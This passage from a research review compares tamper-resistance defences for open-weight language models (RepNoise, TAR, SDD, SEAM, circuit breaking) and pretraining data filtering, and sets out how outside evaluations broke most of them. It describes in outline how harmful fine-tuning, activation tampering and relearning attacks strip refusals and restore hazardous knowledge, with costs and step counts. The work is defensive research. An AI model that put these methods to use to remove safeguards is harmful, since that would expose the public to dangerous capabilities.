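The noise term is based on a result from information theory. If *X* is the input, *Z* the activations and *Y* the output, then the output can't contain more information about the input than the activations do: I(*X*; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z*). If the activations for harmful text were pure noise, the later layers couldn't recover any information about that text. In theory ℓ_noise is a KL divergence, but the true distribution of the activations is unknown, so Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, a distance they can estimate from samples. They apply both the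 noise and ascent terms at every layer, and leave out the tokens that a harmful answer shares with its safe counterpart so that the model can still process the question.

They hardened Llama-2-7b-chat and then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. The scores below come from a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. Every model in the table scored 0.05 before the attack.

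| Method | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More training on refusals | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Protection against the stronger attack clearly depends on the noise term. More refusal training gave no protection, which fits the wrapper explanation. The choice of layers also mattered. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during hardening, the attack succeeded as well as it did against the undefended model, but freezing roughly the last third made almost no difference.

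The defence reduced the model's capabilities only slightly. Its general knowledge score fell from 46% to 45% and its science score from 74% to 72%, and it learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as before. Harmless training may weaken the defence, though. After the model was trained on one of those five tasks, the weakest attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27 instead of 0.08.

RepNoise also met part of the generalization condition. It held when the attack used categories of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the hardening data, with scores no higher than 0.14, but those categories came from the same dataset. An attack with harmful questions from a different dataset broke the defence, and hardening on harmful questions didn't protect against training on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues also defeated RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data. The quadratic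 example predicts roughly this result for a defence that makes harmful text harder to learn but not impossible.

### Making the attack damage the model

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge was also poor. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one who needs a working model. Self-degrading defences are designed to cause this damage.

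*SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a model resist hostile fine-tuning by changing only its training data. It pairs about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with cyberbullying might get a short biography of a novelist. A text-similarity check removes pairs in which the answer happens to be relevant. The model then trains on the remaining pairs in the ordinary way.

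SDD's reasoning is that an attacker has to make harmful answers more likely than the model's existing answers. Normally those are refusals, which the attacker has no reason to keep. With SDD they are high-quality ordinary answers, so the attack should reduce the model's general ability to produce good answers. The weak point in this argument is that the attack only trains the model to make an ordinary answer, such as a biography, less likely *after a request about cyberbullying*, and nothing in the loss requires biographies to get worse elsewhere. The accompanying theorem shows only that general accuracy falls under some parameter settings, so the case for SDD depends on the experiments.

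In those experiments, Chen, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 harmful examples. Afterward, 80.0% of the undefended model's answers got the worst harm rating, compared with none of the answers from the model defended with SDD. The attack also cut the defended model's general knowledge score from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. Harmless fine-tuning raised the score slightly, to 49.1%, and SDD by itself did not measurably reduce the model's capabilities.

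The 0% result counts only answers that got the worst rating, so it doesn't rule out less severe harm. Before any attack, SDD raised the average harm rating from 1.06 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, and a model that answers a dangerous request with irrelevant text, such as a biography, hasn't clearly refused. Chen, Lu and colleagues offer a version that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant answer. When they applied SDD to the base Llama-2-7b, before any alignment, 18.1% of answers got the worst rating after the same attack. SDD therefore worked better as a hardening stage than as a first round of safety training, although the chat model also benefited from Meta's alignment work.

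SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, builds the coupling into the loss. Let *g*_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

L_sd = cos(*g*_a, *g*_b)

An attacker who takes a small step of size η along −*g*_a changes the ordinary loss by about

−η × ‖*g*_a‖ × ‖*g*_b‖ × cos(*g*_a, *g*_b)

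If the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 0.5, and η = 0.1, the harmful loss falls by 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 whatever the angle between them. The ordinary loss falls by 0.1 if the cosine of that angle is 1, stays the same if it is 0, and rises by 0.1 if it is −1. When the cosine is −1, every small step that improves harmful ability worsens ordinary ability.

The full loss is L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd. The unlearning term L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. L_up trains the model to refuse, and without it the model's general performance dropped nearly to the level of guessing. Without the self-destruction term L_sd, the model was still safe at first but no longer self-destructed.

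Minimizing L_sd directly would require the Hessian, which for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10^19 entries. Wang and colleagues avoid it by measuring how the gradients change after a tiny move of length about ε:

(1/ε) × {[*g*_b(θ + ε(*u*_a − *cu*_b)) − *g*_b(θ)] / ‖*g*_b‖ + [*g*_a(θ + ε(*u*_b − *cu*_a)) − *g*_a(θ)] / ‖*g*_a‖}

where *u*_a and *u*_b are the gradients scaled to length 1 and *c* is their cosine. The error shrinks in proportion to ε, but rounding errors take over if ε is too small, and they settled on 0.001. The coupling term still accounts for about two-thirds of the training time.

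They hardened Llama-2-7b for 500 steps and attacked it for 250 steps with 1,000 harmful examples. In one test they used seven categories of harm for hardening and the other seven for the attack. The table gives the harmfulness score and the average score on four general benchmarks, both in percent.

| Attack's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness, ability | SEAM: harmfulness, ability |
|---|---|---|
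| No attack | 5.0, 51.6 | 3.8, 50.9 |
| Lowest | 27.1, 51.9 | 11.7, 49.7 |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 78.5, 50.2 | 1.5, 47.7 |
| 5 times the lowest | 79.6, 48.8 | 0.0, 33.7 |
| 10 times the lowest | 77.5, 48.9 | 0.0, 26.6 |

This addresses the problem in the quadratic example, because an attacker who takes larger steps to get past the flat region destroys the model faster. SEAM lowered capability scores by less than a point on average, and it reduced the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous from 24% to 16%.

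Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its ability exceeds 30%. The mildest attack, which used the lowest learning rate, was the most effective, but it only just met that standard. They report that no attack succeeded when its categories of harm matched those in the hardening data.

An attacker could also try to improve harmful and ordinary ability together. Some small step does both unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, and mixing ordinary examples into the attack is a natural way to look for one. Wang and colleagues tried mixtures with up to 20% harmful data. At 20%, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6%, while SEAM's rose only to 9.5%, with no loss of general ability. They also report that SEAM withstood attacks with an added term to protect ordinary performance. But they leave to future work attacks designed specifically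 to gain one harmful skill while preserving the model's other abilities, which a capable attacker would try next. The coupling also holds only near the released weights, since both gradients change as training moves the model away.

### What hardening can promise in principle

If harmful knowledge is still in the weights, a hardening stage can only increase the training an attacker needs to recover it. It can't provide strong resistance, which would have to hold however much the attacker trains. The hardened model is only a few hundred updates away from the original, so weights with the full harmful ability exist nearby, and the attacker has to find them.

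The quadratic example shows why flatness alone is a poor guarantee. Replace *w* with *su*, where *s* is a constant and *u* is the new weight. The loss becomes ½*ks*²*u*², so choosing *s* = 0.32 reduces the curvature from 1 to about 0.1. The model's outputs and knowledge stay the same. The defender has only rescaled the weight, and an attacker can reverse that. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues more broadly, on theoretical grounds, that defences that work by slowing training have fundamental limits. It recommends cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising.

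Self-destruction is meant instead to leave the attacker with a useless model. This is more useful against a careless attacker than a patient one, who can start again with a fresh copy and may not care about losing general ability if the harmful skill survives.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a method has removed knowledge or only hidden it. One useful test is to fine-tune the model on text that doesn't contain the missing subject. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with biology text from outside the hazardous area, and the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 31.2% to 68% and 60% at two learning rates. The training text is unlikely to have taught the model those answers, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. TAR stayed at 24% in the same test. That could mean that TAR removed more of the knowledge, but its simulated attacks had included a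 phase of training on similar text, so the model may only have learned to withstand this kind of attack. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison with a model that never learned the subject, which is possible only by filtering the pretraining data. A more immediate question is whether these defences withstand attackers their inventors didn't choose. Hossain and colleagues have tested 21 models, some of them hardened, with nine kinds of attack.

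## How do these defences hold up when other researchers test them?

Most of these defences do much worse than their inventors reported. Papers that introduce them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best result from outside testers is several hundred steps. Stronger attacks explain some of the gap, but a surprising amount comes from small choices in the original tests.

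### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR. They used the models that the developers had released, and mostly ran attacks that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

Rosati and colleagues' code for testing RepNoise presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The originally published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the hardened model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When they replaced the original code with a widely used training library, the attack worked more consistently, and RepNoise gave no real protection.

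TAR had the same problem. In their preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues called it the first method to withstand the red-teaming they considered. They reported that two attacks on the biology safeguard failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous questions only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and each attack's most successful run raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's 70%. The attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so the experiment counts against the preprint's claim that TAR resists thousands of steps, but it doesn't test the later, narrower claim that TAR protects consistently for 500.

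An attacker needs only one successful run, so the average over runs is the wrong number to report. An attack that works 30% of the time looks weak on average, but five independent tries have an 83% chance of at least one success. Averaging over different attacks can also mislead. Of the preprint's 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 were variations on one approach with one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which broke the defence. Adding more near-copies of a failed attack would have improved TAR's average without making the model safer.

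The question format also hid a weakness in TAR. Its first released version scored at chance on bare multiple-choice questions when testers took the letter with the highest probability as its answer. It scored above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o grade the full answers. The second released version no longer had this problem, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR's model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

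Qi and colleagues' evidence also suggests that neither defence removes harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text from outside the hazardous area largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. TAR's accuracy had stayed at 24% when Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar test, but different training settings were enough to bring the knowledge back, so it was apparently still there, at least in the version that Qi and colleagues tested.

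In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first few updates were enormous, and the researchers who tested it suspect these may have broken the model. If so, TAR's protection depends partly on the attacker training badly.

### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods on equal terms. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried 11 attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or internal activations. The team included inventors of RepNoise and LAT, so they are unlikely to have run those defences badly.

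The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, for the best version of each method.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU plus LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
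| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

In tests that use only prompts, circuit breaking suppresses the knowledge and barely affects conversation, but tampering with the model restores nearly all of that knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help, which casts doubt on the small benefit that Sheshadri and colleagues measured in their own relearning test.

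TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text, and Che and colleagues call the models' robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. The researchers trained nearly all of these models themselves, with at most 1,600 hazardous examples, so a better-tuned version might lose less fluency.

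The same team attacked nine publicly available versions of Llama 3. Meta or other developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests, and tampering worked on all eight, including those with latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning attacks may also be useful for testing models whose weights will never be public. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. A developer could use a short fine-tuning run to estimate cautiously what an unknown prompt might extract.

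### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues give the attacker more freedom. For each pair of model and attack, they try 40 combinations of training settings and keep the most harmful result that lowers MMLU-Pro performance by no more than 10%. Their 21 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and come mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' inventors released: TAR, LAT, circuit breaking, ReFAT (which simulates the removal of refusals during training) and Triplet (which extends circuit breaking by grouping the representations of harmful requests together).

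The nine attacks include three kinds of openly harmful fine-tuning, three that train a model to respond to a particular jailbreak, and two that use only harmless text. The ninth alters the internal representation of the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It took too much compute to repeat 40 times, so it ran with fixed settings.

Every model reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. A model that answered every harmful request, with ratings of 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, would score 0.75. So for each model, hardened or not, at least one attack made it thoroughly compliant with little loss of general ability.

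TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 and was the only one of the five defences whose refusals clearly lasted. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama and about 9% to 13% for the other four defences. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored 0.45. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 0.10.

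Part of this drop comes from the answer format. TAR's model failed to give a letter in 22% of its responses, usually writing out one of the options instead, and the automatic marker counted these as wrong. When a language model judged the content of the answers, the score rose to 0.24. Format therefore explains about 6 of the 27 points lost, and the rest seems to be real damage to the model.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reach a similar conclusion about TAR using a different measure. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Each time, they multiply its safety (the share of hazardous biology questions it gets wrong) by its capability (its average accuracy on three general tests), then combine the products over the whole run. TAR came last of 11 models, scoring 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. The LAT model scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316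 of an undefended Llama 3.1.

TAR's component scores in that test were 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Random guessing would score about 0.75 and 0.25, so the model did worse than guessing on both kinds of question, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer. The measure is also unfair to self-degrading defences such as SEAM and SDD, because it penalizes them when an attack ruins the model, which is what they are designed to make happen.

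Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. In a version of Hossain and colleagues' scores that uses a second automated judge, the post-trained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.69 after malicious attacks and its base model averaged 0.72. For Llama 3, the post-trained model scored higher than the base model (0.76 and 0.73), and the gap was much larger for the 1-billion-parameter version (0.74 and 0.57). The two 8-billion-parameter Llamas refused equally often after the attacks, but the instruction-tuned one wrote better harmful answers. Small models can also look robust because their harmful answers are worse. The base Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 8 billion, although the two refused at similar rates.

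### Why the verdict on Triplet changed

The latest version of *TAMPERBENCH*, by Hossain and colleagues, finds that defences largely fail. In February 2026, the paper's abstract called Triplet "a leading alignment-stage defense", but the latest version omits that description. The earlier abstract appears on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization involved in the work.

Even the earlier results gave limited support for Triplet. It lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by 0.25, but the worst case by only 0.01. An attacker who tried several methods would therefore have ended up with a model almost as harmful as without Triplet.

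The latest version strengthens the attacks: it uses far more harmful data, no longer hides it among harmless examples, and allows longer training. The lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from 0.68 to 0.74, and TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12 instead of 0.21. Triplet, now called CRL, averaged 0.70 according to the second judge, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Triplet's averages in the two versions come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of its earlier advantage probably depended on weak attacks. Samuel Simko, who led the work on Triplet, is also on the TamperBench team, which makes the less favourable result more credible.

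### Giving the defences a better chance

A defence can fail an outside test because the testers implemented it badly. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven defences and checked most of them in settings close to the original ones. The seven include CTRL, which rewrites training examples into text that is more predictable to a model, and RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests and aren't needed for ordinary tasks.

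| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CTRL | Harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| TAR | Five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |
| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10% harmful data | 7% of answers harmful; its inventors reported 15% |
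| CRL (Triplet) | GCG prompt attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack success fell from 15% to 5% |
| SDD | Fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples | Resisted 10; general ability fell with 50 and 100 |
| RSN-Tune | Harmless fine-tuning | No benefit, even with the inventors' code |

Most of these defences have some effect under the right conditions. TAR's effect on refusals is tiny, consistent with the weak results its inventors reported. SDD worked only after the testers raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value.

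Some of the damage to capability had also gone unnoticed. T-Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro score of Llama 3 8B from about 0.4 to 0.08. Its inventors had measured accuracy only after fine-tuning the model on a new task, which can hide damage to its other abilities. CTRL did equally badly, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so the cause is probably the data or the training settings.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack and let the defender tune the defence's settings. Booster then cut the StrongREJECT score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This is by far the best result for a defence in their work, and it suggests that testing a method at its default settings can badly understate what it can do. But the defender had 30 trials, each scored against the version of the attack that had worked best on the undefended model. A real attacker acts after the defender and can tune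 the attack to the defended model.

### How much the failures prove

The Booster result supports the common reply that many defences were never meant for an attacker with full control. Booster and T-Vaccine assume a customer who uploads partly harmful data to a fine-tuning service. RSN-Tune is for harmless fine-tuning, and CRL is for attacks on prompts and their internal representations. Their failure in TamperBench doesn't make them useless for those purposes. Qi and colleagues make a similar point with a rating for safes called TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. They would like each defence to come with a similar claim stating which changes to a model it covers, and to be tested against attacks designed to break it.

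The reply is much weaker for TAR and RepNoise, because their inventors claimed to protect open weights. Even a defence that survived every fine-tuning attack would leave the model open to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that methods requiring no fine-tuning raised attack success against TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, though TAR held up better than SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning alone is too narrow a test for models that people run themselves.

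Model size is a more serious limitation. TamperBench tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, apart from trials at 32 and 70 billion. Che and colleagues used only derivatives of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all five released defences in TamperBench start from that model. A method that fails on it could conceivably work on a larger or newer one, but there is no obvious reason to expect this, and Ji and colleagues found that the initial loss of safety was steeper in larger models.

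The limit on lost capability is also imprecise. Hossain and colleagues measure capability with 140 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.04. With 40 attempts per attack, some damaged models will fall within the limit by luck. That could slightly inflate individual scores, but it can't plausibly explain why all 21 models failed.

None of these results show how well data filtering works. TamperBench covers only defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not those meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of it. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, got the top score in *TamperTest*, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suspect that its carefully selected and synthetic training data may be the reason. They didn't test this, which would require training otherwise identical models with and without the hazardous material.

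## Does leaving knowledge out of pretraining outlast removing it later?

In experiments that compare the two directly, leaving knowledge out of pretraining outlasts removing it later. Teaching a model the missing knowledge takes 1.5 to more than ten times as much fine-tuning if the model never learned it as it does if a developer removed it afterwards. But undoing even a good filter on the pretraining data can cost less than $100.

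### Filtering the data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of selected text, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two steps. The first takes very little computation and checks each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which lets through harmless text that uses the same words. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

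O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the selected documents. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but added the classifier for the selected documents and removed 5.0% of them. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining data more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

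To measure what the models knew, the researchers started from the biology part of WMDP, the question set that Tamirisa, Che and their colleagues also used. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote WMDP's 4,157 multiple-choice questions about subjects close to dangerous knowledge, so that they could publish the test safely. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help because it can't put the facts together.

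The biology questions also have a flaw. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, whereas guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model was only trained to about 50%, so a model could nearly match it without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests:

- The first keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone.
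- The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. It measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, adjusted for length.

Filtered models scored at chance on the second test, with no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology. Before any tampering, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking did about as well. It was slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the other.

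### What fine-tuning did to the filtered models

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which the researchers put at more than ten times what earlier post-training methods had achieved. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, alone and combined with latent adversarial training (LAT). They left out TAR because of its cost and because it damages the model, so the comparison covers only defences that leave the model usable.

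Harmless fine-tuning gave an even clearer result. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject unchanged. Circuit breaking had apparently only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had little of it to recover.

Filtering did worse against attacks on internal activations, which were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the other test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks taught the models to guess better, which would mean the multiple-choice test still partly measures test-taking skill.

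O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information, in addition to filtering. They had a language model rewrite the documents on the unwanted subject in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes, and mixed these into the last phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real subject during an attack, but the researchers found no compelling evidence of an advantage over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised scores on the proxy questions. They guess that the documents familiarized the models with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests. Rewriting each document separately may also have failed to teach the models a consistent set of falsehoods.

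Ten thousand steps are not many in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on an H200 GPU and costs $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the real obstacle, and point out that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But Li and colleagues give that figure for the benchmark, which is a set of questions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of collecting training documents. The argument is stronger for secret or tacit knowledge than for knowledge in published papers.

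### Is the slow recovery an artefact?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raised a more fundamental challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rescaling a weight can change how fast gradient descent learns without changing anything the model knows, as in the earlier example where *su* replaced *w*. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way, which left the models' outputs the same but changed how they responded to 293 updates on biology questions.

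| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the resistance of the filtered models is an artefact of how the weights are written. These results don't fully support that. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one on questions outside the attack's training data. Chance could explain that gap, since each model had three runs and the standard deviations for these two were as high as five points, but it could also explain part of the apparent catching up. The attack was also short, and the mathematics covers plain gradient descent, so other optimizers need their own analysis. A test over 10,000 steps, with each model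 rescaled to learn as fast as possible, would be more informative.

In theory, a model whose answers contain no information about a subject may still be able to learn it quickly. Suppose a model has excellent internal features but its final layer is all zeros. It gives the same output for every question, yet one training step may be enough to make its answers informative. Similarly, filtering can guarantee that the weights contain nothing from particular documents, but other documents may have taught the model most of what it needs to learn the subject quickly. Researchers therefore need to measure a filter's durability directly, however strong the evidence that the data are clean.

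### How RMU removes knowledge

Most comparisons between filtering and later removal use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods. Its loss, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives it, has two terms:

L(θ) = E_forget[(1/*n*) Σ ‖*M*_θ(*t*) − *cu*‖²] + α × E_retain[(1/*n*) Σ ‖*M*_θ(*t*) − *M*_0(*t*)‖²]

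Here *M*_θ(*t*) is the model's internal activation at token *t*, *M*_0(*t*) is the original model's activation, and *n* is the number of tokens in the text. The vector *u* has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for every token of unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

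RMU trains only some of the lower layers. In practice, detecting an unwanted concept distorts the model's activations for the rest of the prompt. The later layers haven't changed, so an attacker may only need to stop the distortion. That would explain why the RMU model in Tamirisa and colleagues' test recovered its hazardous knowledge after training on neighbouring biology.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

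A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, tried to preserve knowledge of biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The medical tokens were filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences coherent but lets the model learn something from medical words as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

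Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impractical, so Rathi and Radford labelled them with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to filter the pretraining data.

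At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained with either token or document filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

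Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, using the learning rate that got it there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The RMU model had started with by far the worst predictions, but they improved almost immediately.

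The 1.5-fold gap matters more for current practice than the 13-fold gap, because document filtering is the more common method. It suggests that filtering can be only slightly more durable than unlearning if the remaining documents still cover enough of the subject.

Filtering's advantage over later removal seems to grow with model size. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge shrank as a share of pretraining for every method, but it shrank faster for RMU than for filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, likewise found that the effect of filtering grew between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts that only the filtered documents contain. Their largest models had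 only one run each, and their fine-tuning attack used 0.5 million tokens at every size, a shrinking share of pretraining as models grow.

The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. No published filtering experiment has used a language model close to the size of a frontier model.

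### Imperfect filters and removable parameters

Filters miss some unwanted documents and remove others that should stay. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter can catch 98% of unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it removes is unwanted. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold and a larger model, although stricter thresholds also reduced general ability somewhat.

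Shilov and colleagues try to make such mistakes matter less. Their method, selective gradient masking, trains on the unwanted material but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. It is a variant of the approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. In their main experiment, each block of the network reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP units for the unwanted subject. Training depends on the label of the text:

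- For text labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes predictions, but only the reserved parameters learn.
- For text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For text with no confident label, the whole network makes predictions and learns as usual.

The method's advantage is in handling unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in a subject, they also store most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, all of which a filter would have let through. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the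 unlabelled total.

They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Recovering that knowledge took 92 million biology tokens with gradient masking, compared with 13 million after RMU. It took 85 million with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million with a broad filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table compares these results with Rathi and Radford's experiment, with RMU set to 1.

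| Method | Tokens to recover medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Tokens to recover biology, 254 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 6.5 (narrow), 7 (broad) |
| Token loss masking | 3 | Not tested |
| Token removal | 13 | Not tested |
| Selective gradient masking | Not tested | 7 |

Results for document filtering vary widely, so there is no single figure for how much longer filtering lasts. Model size can't explain this variation if the gap grows with scale. One possible reason is that a Wikipedia article usually keeps to one subject, while medical advice appears on many kinds of web pages.

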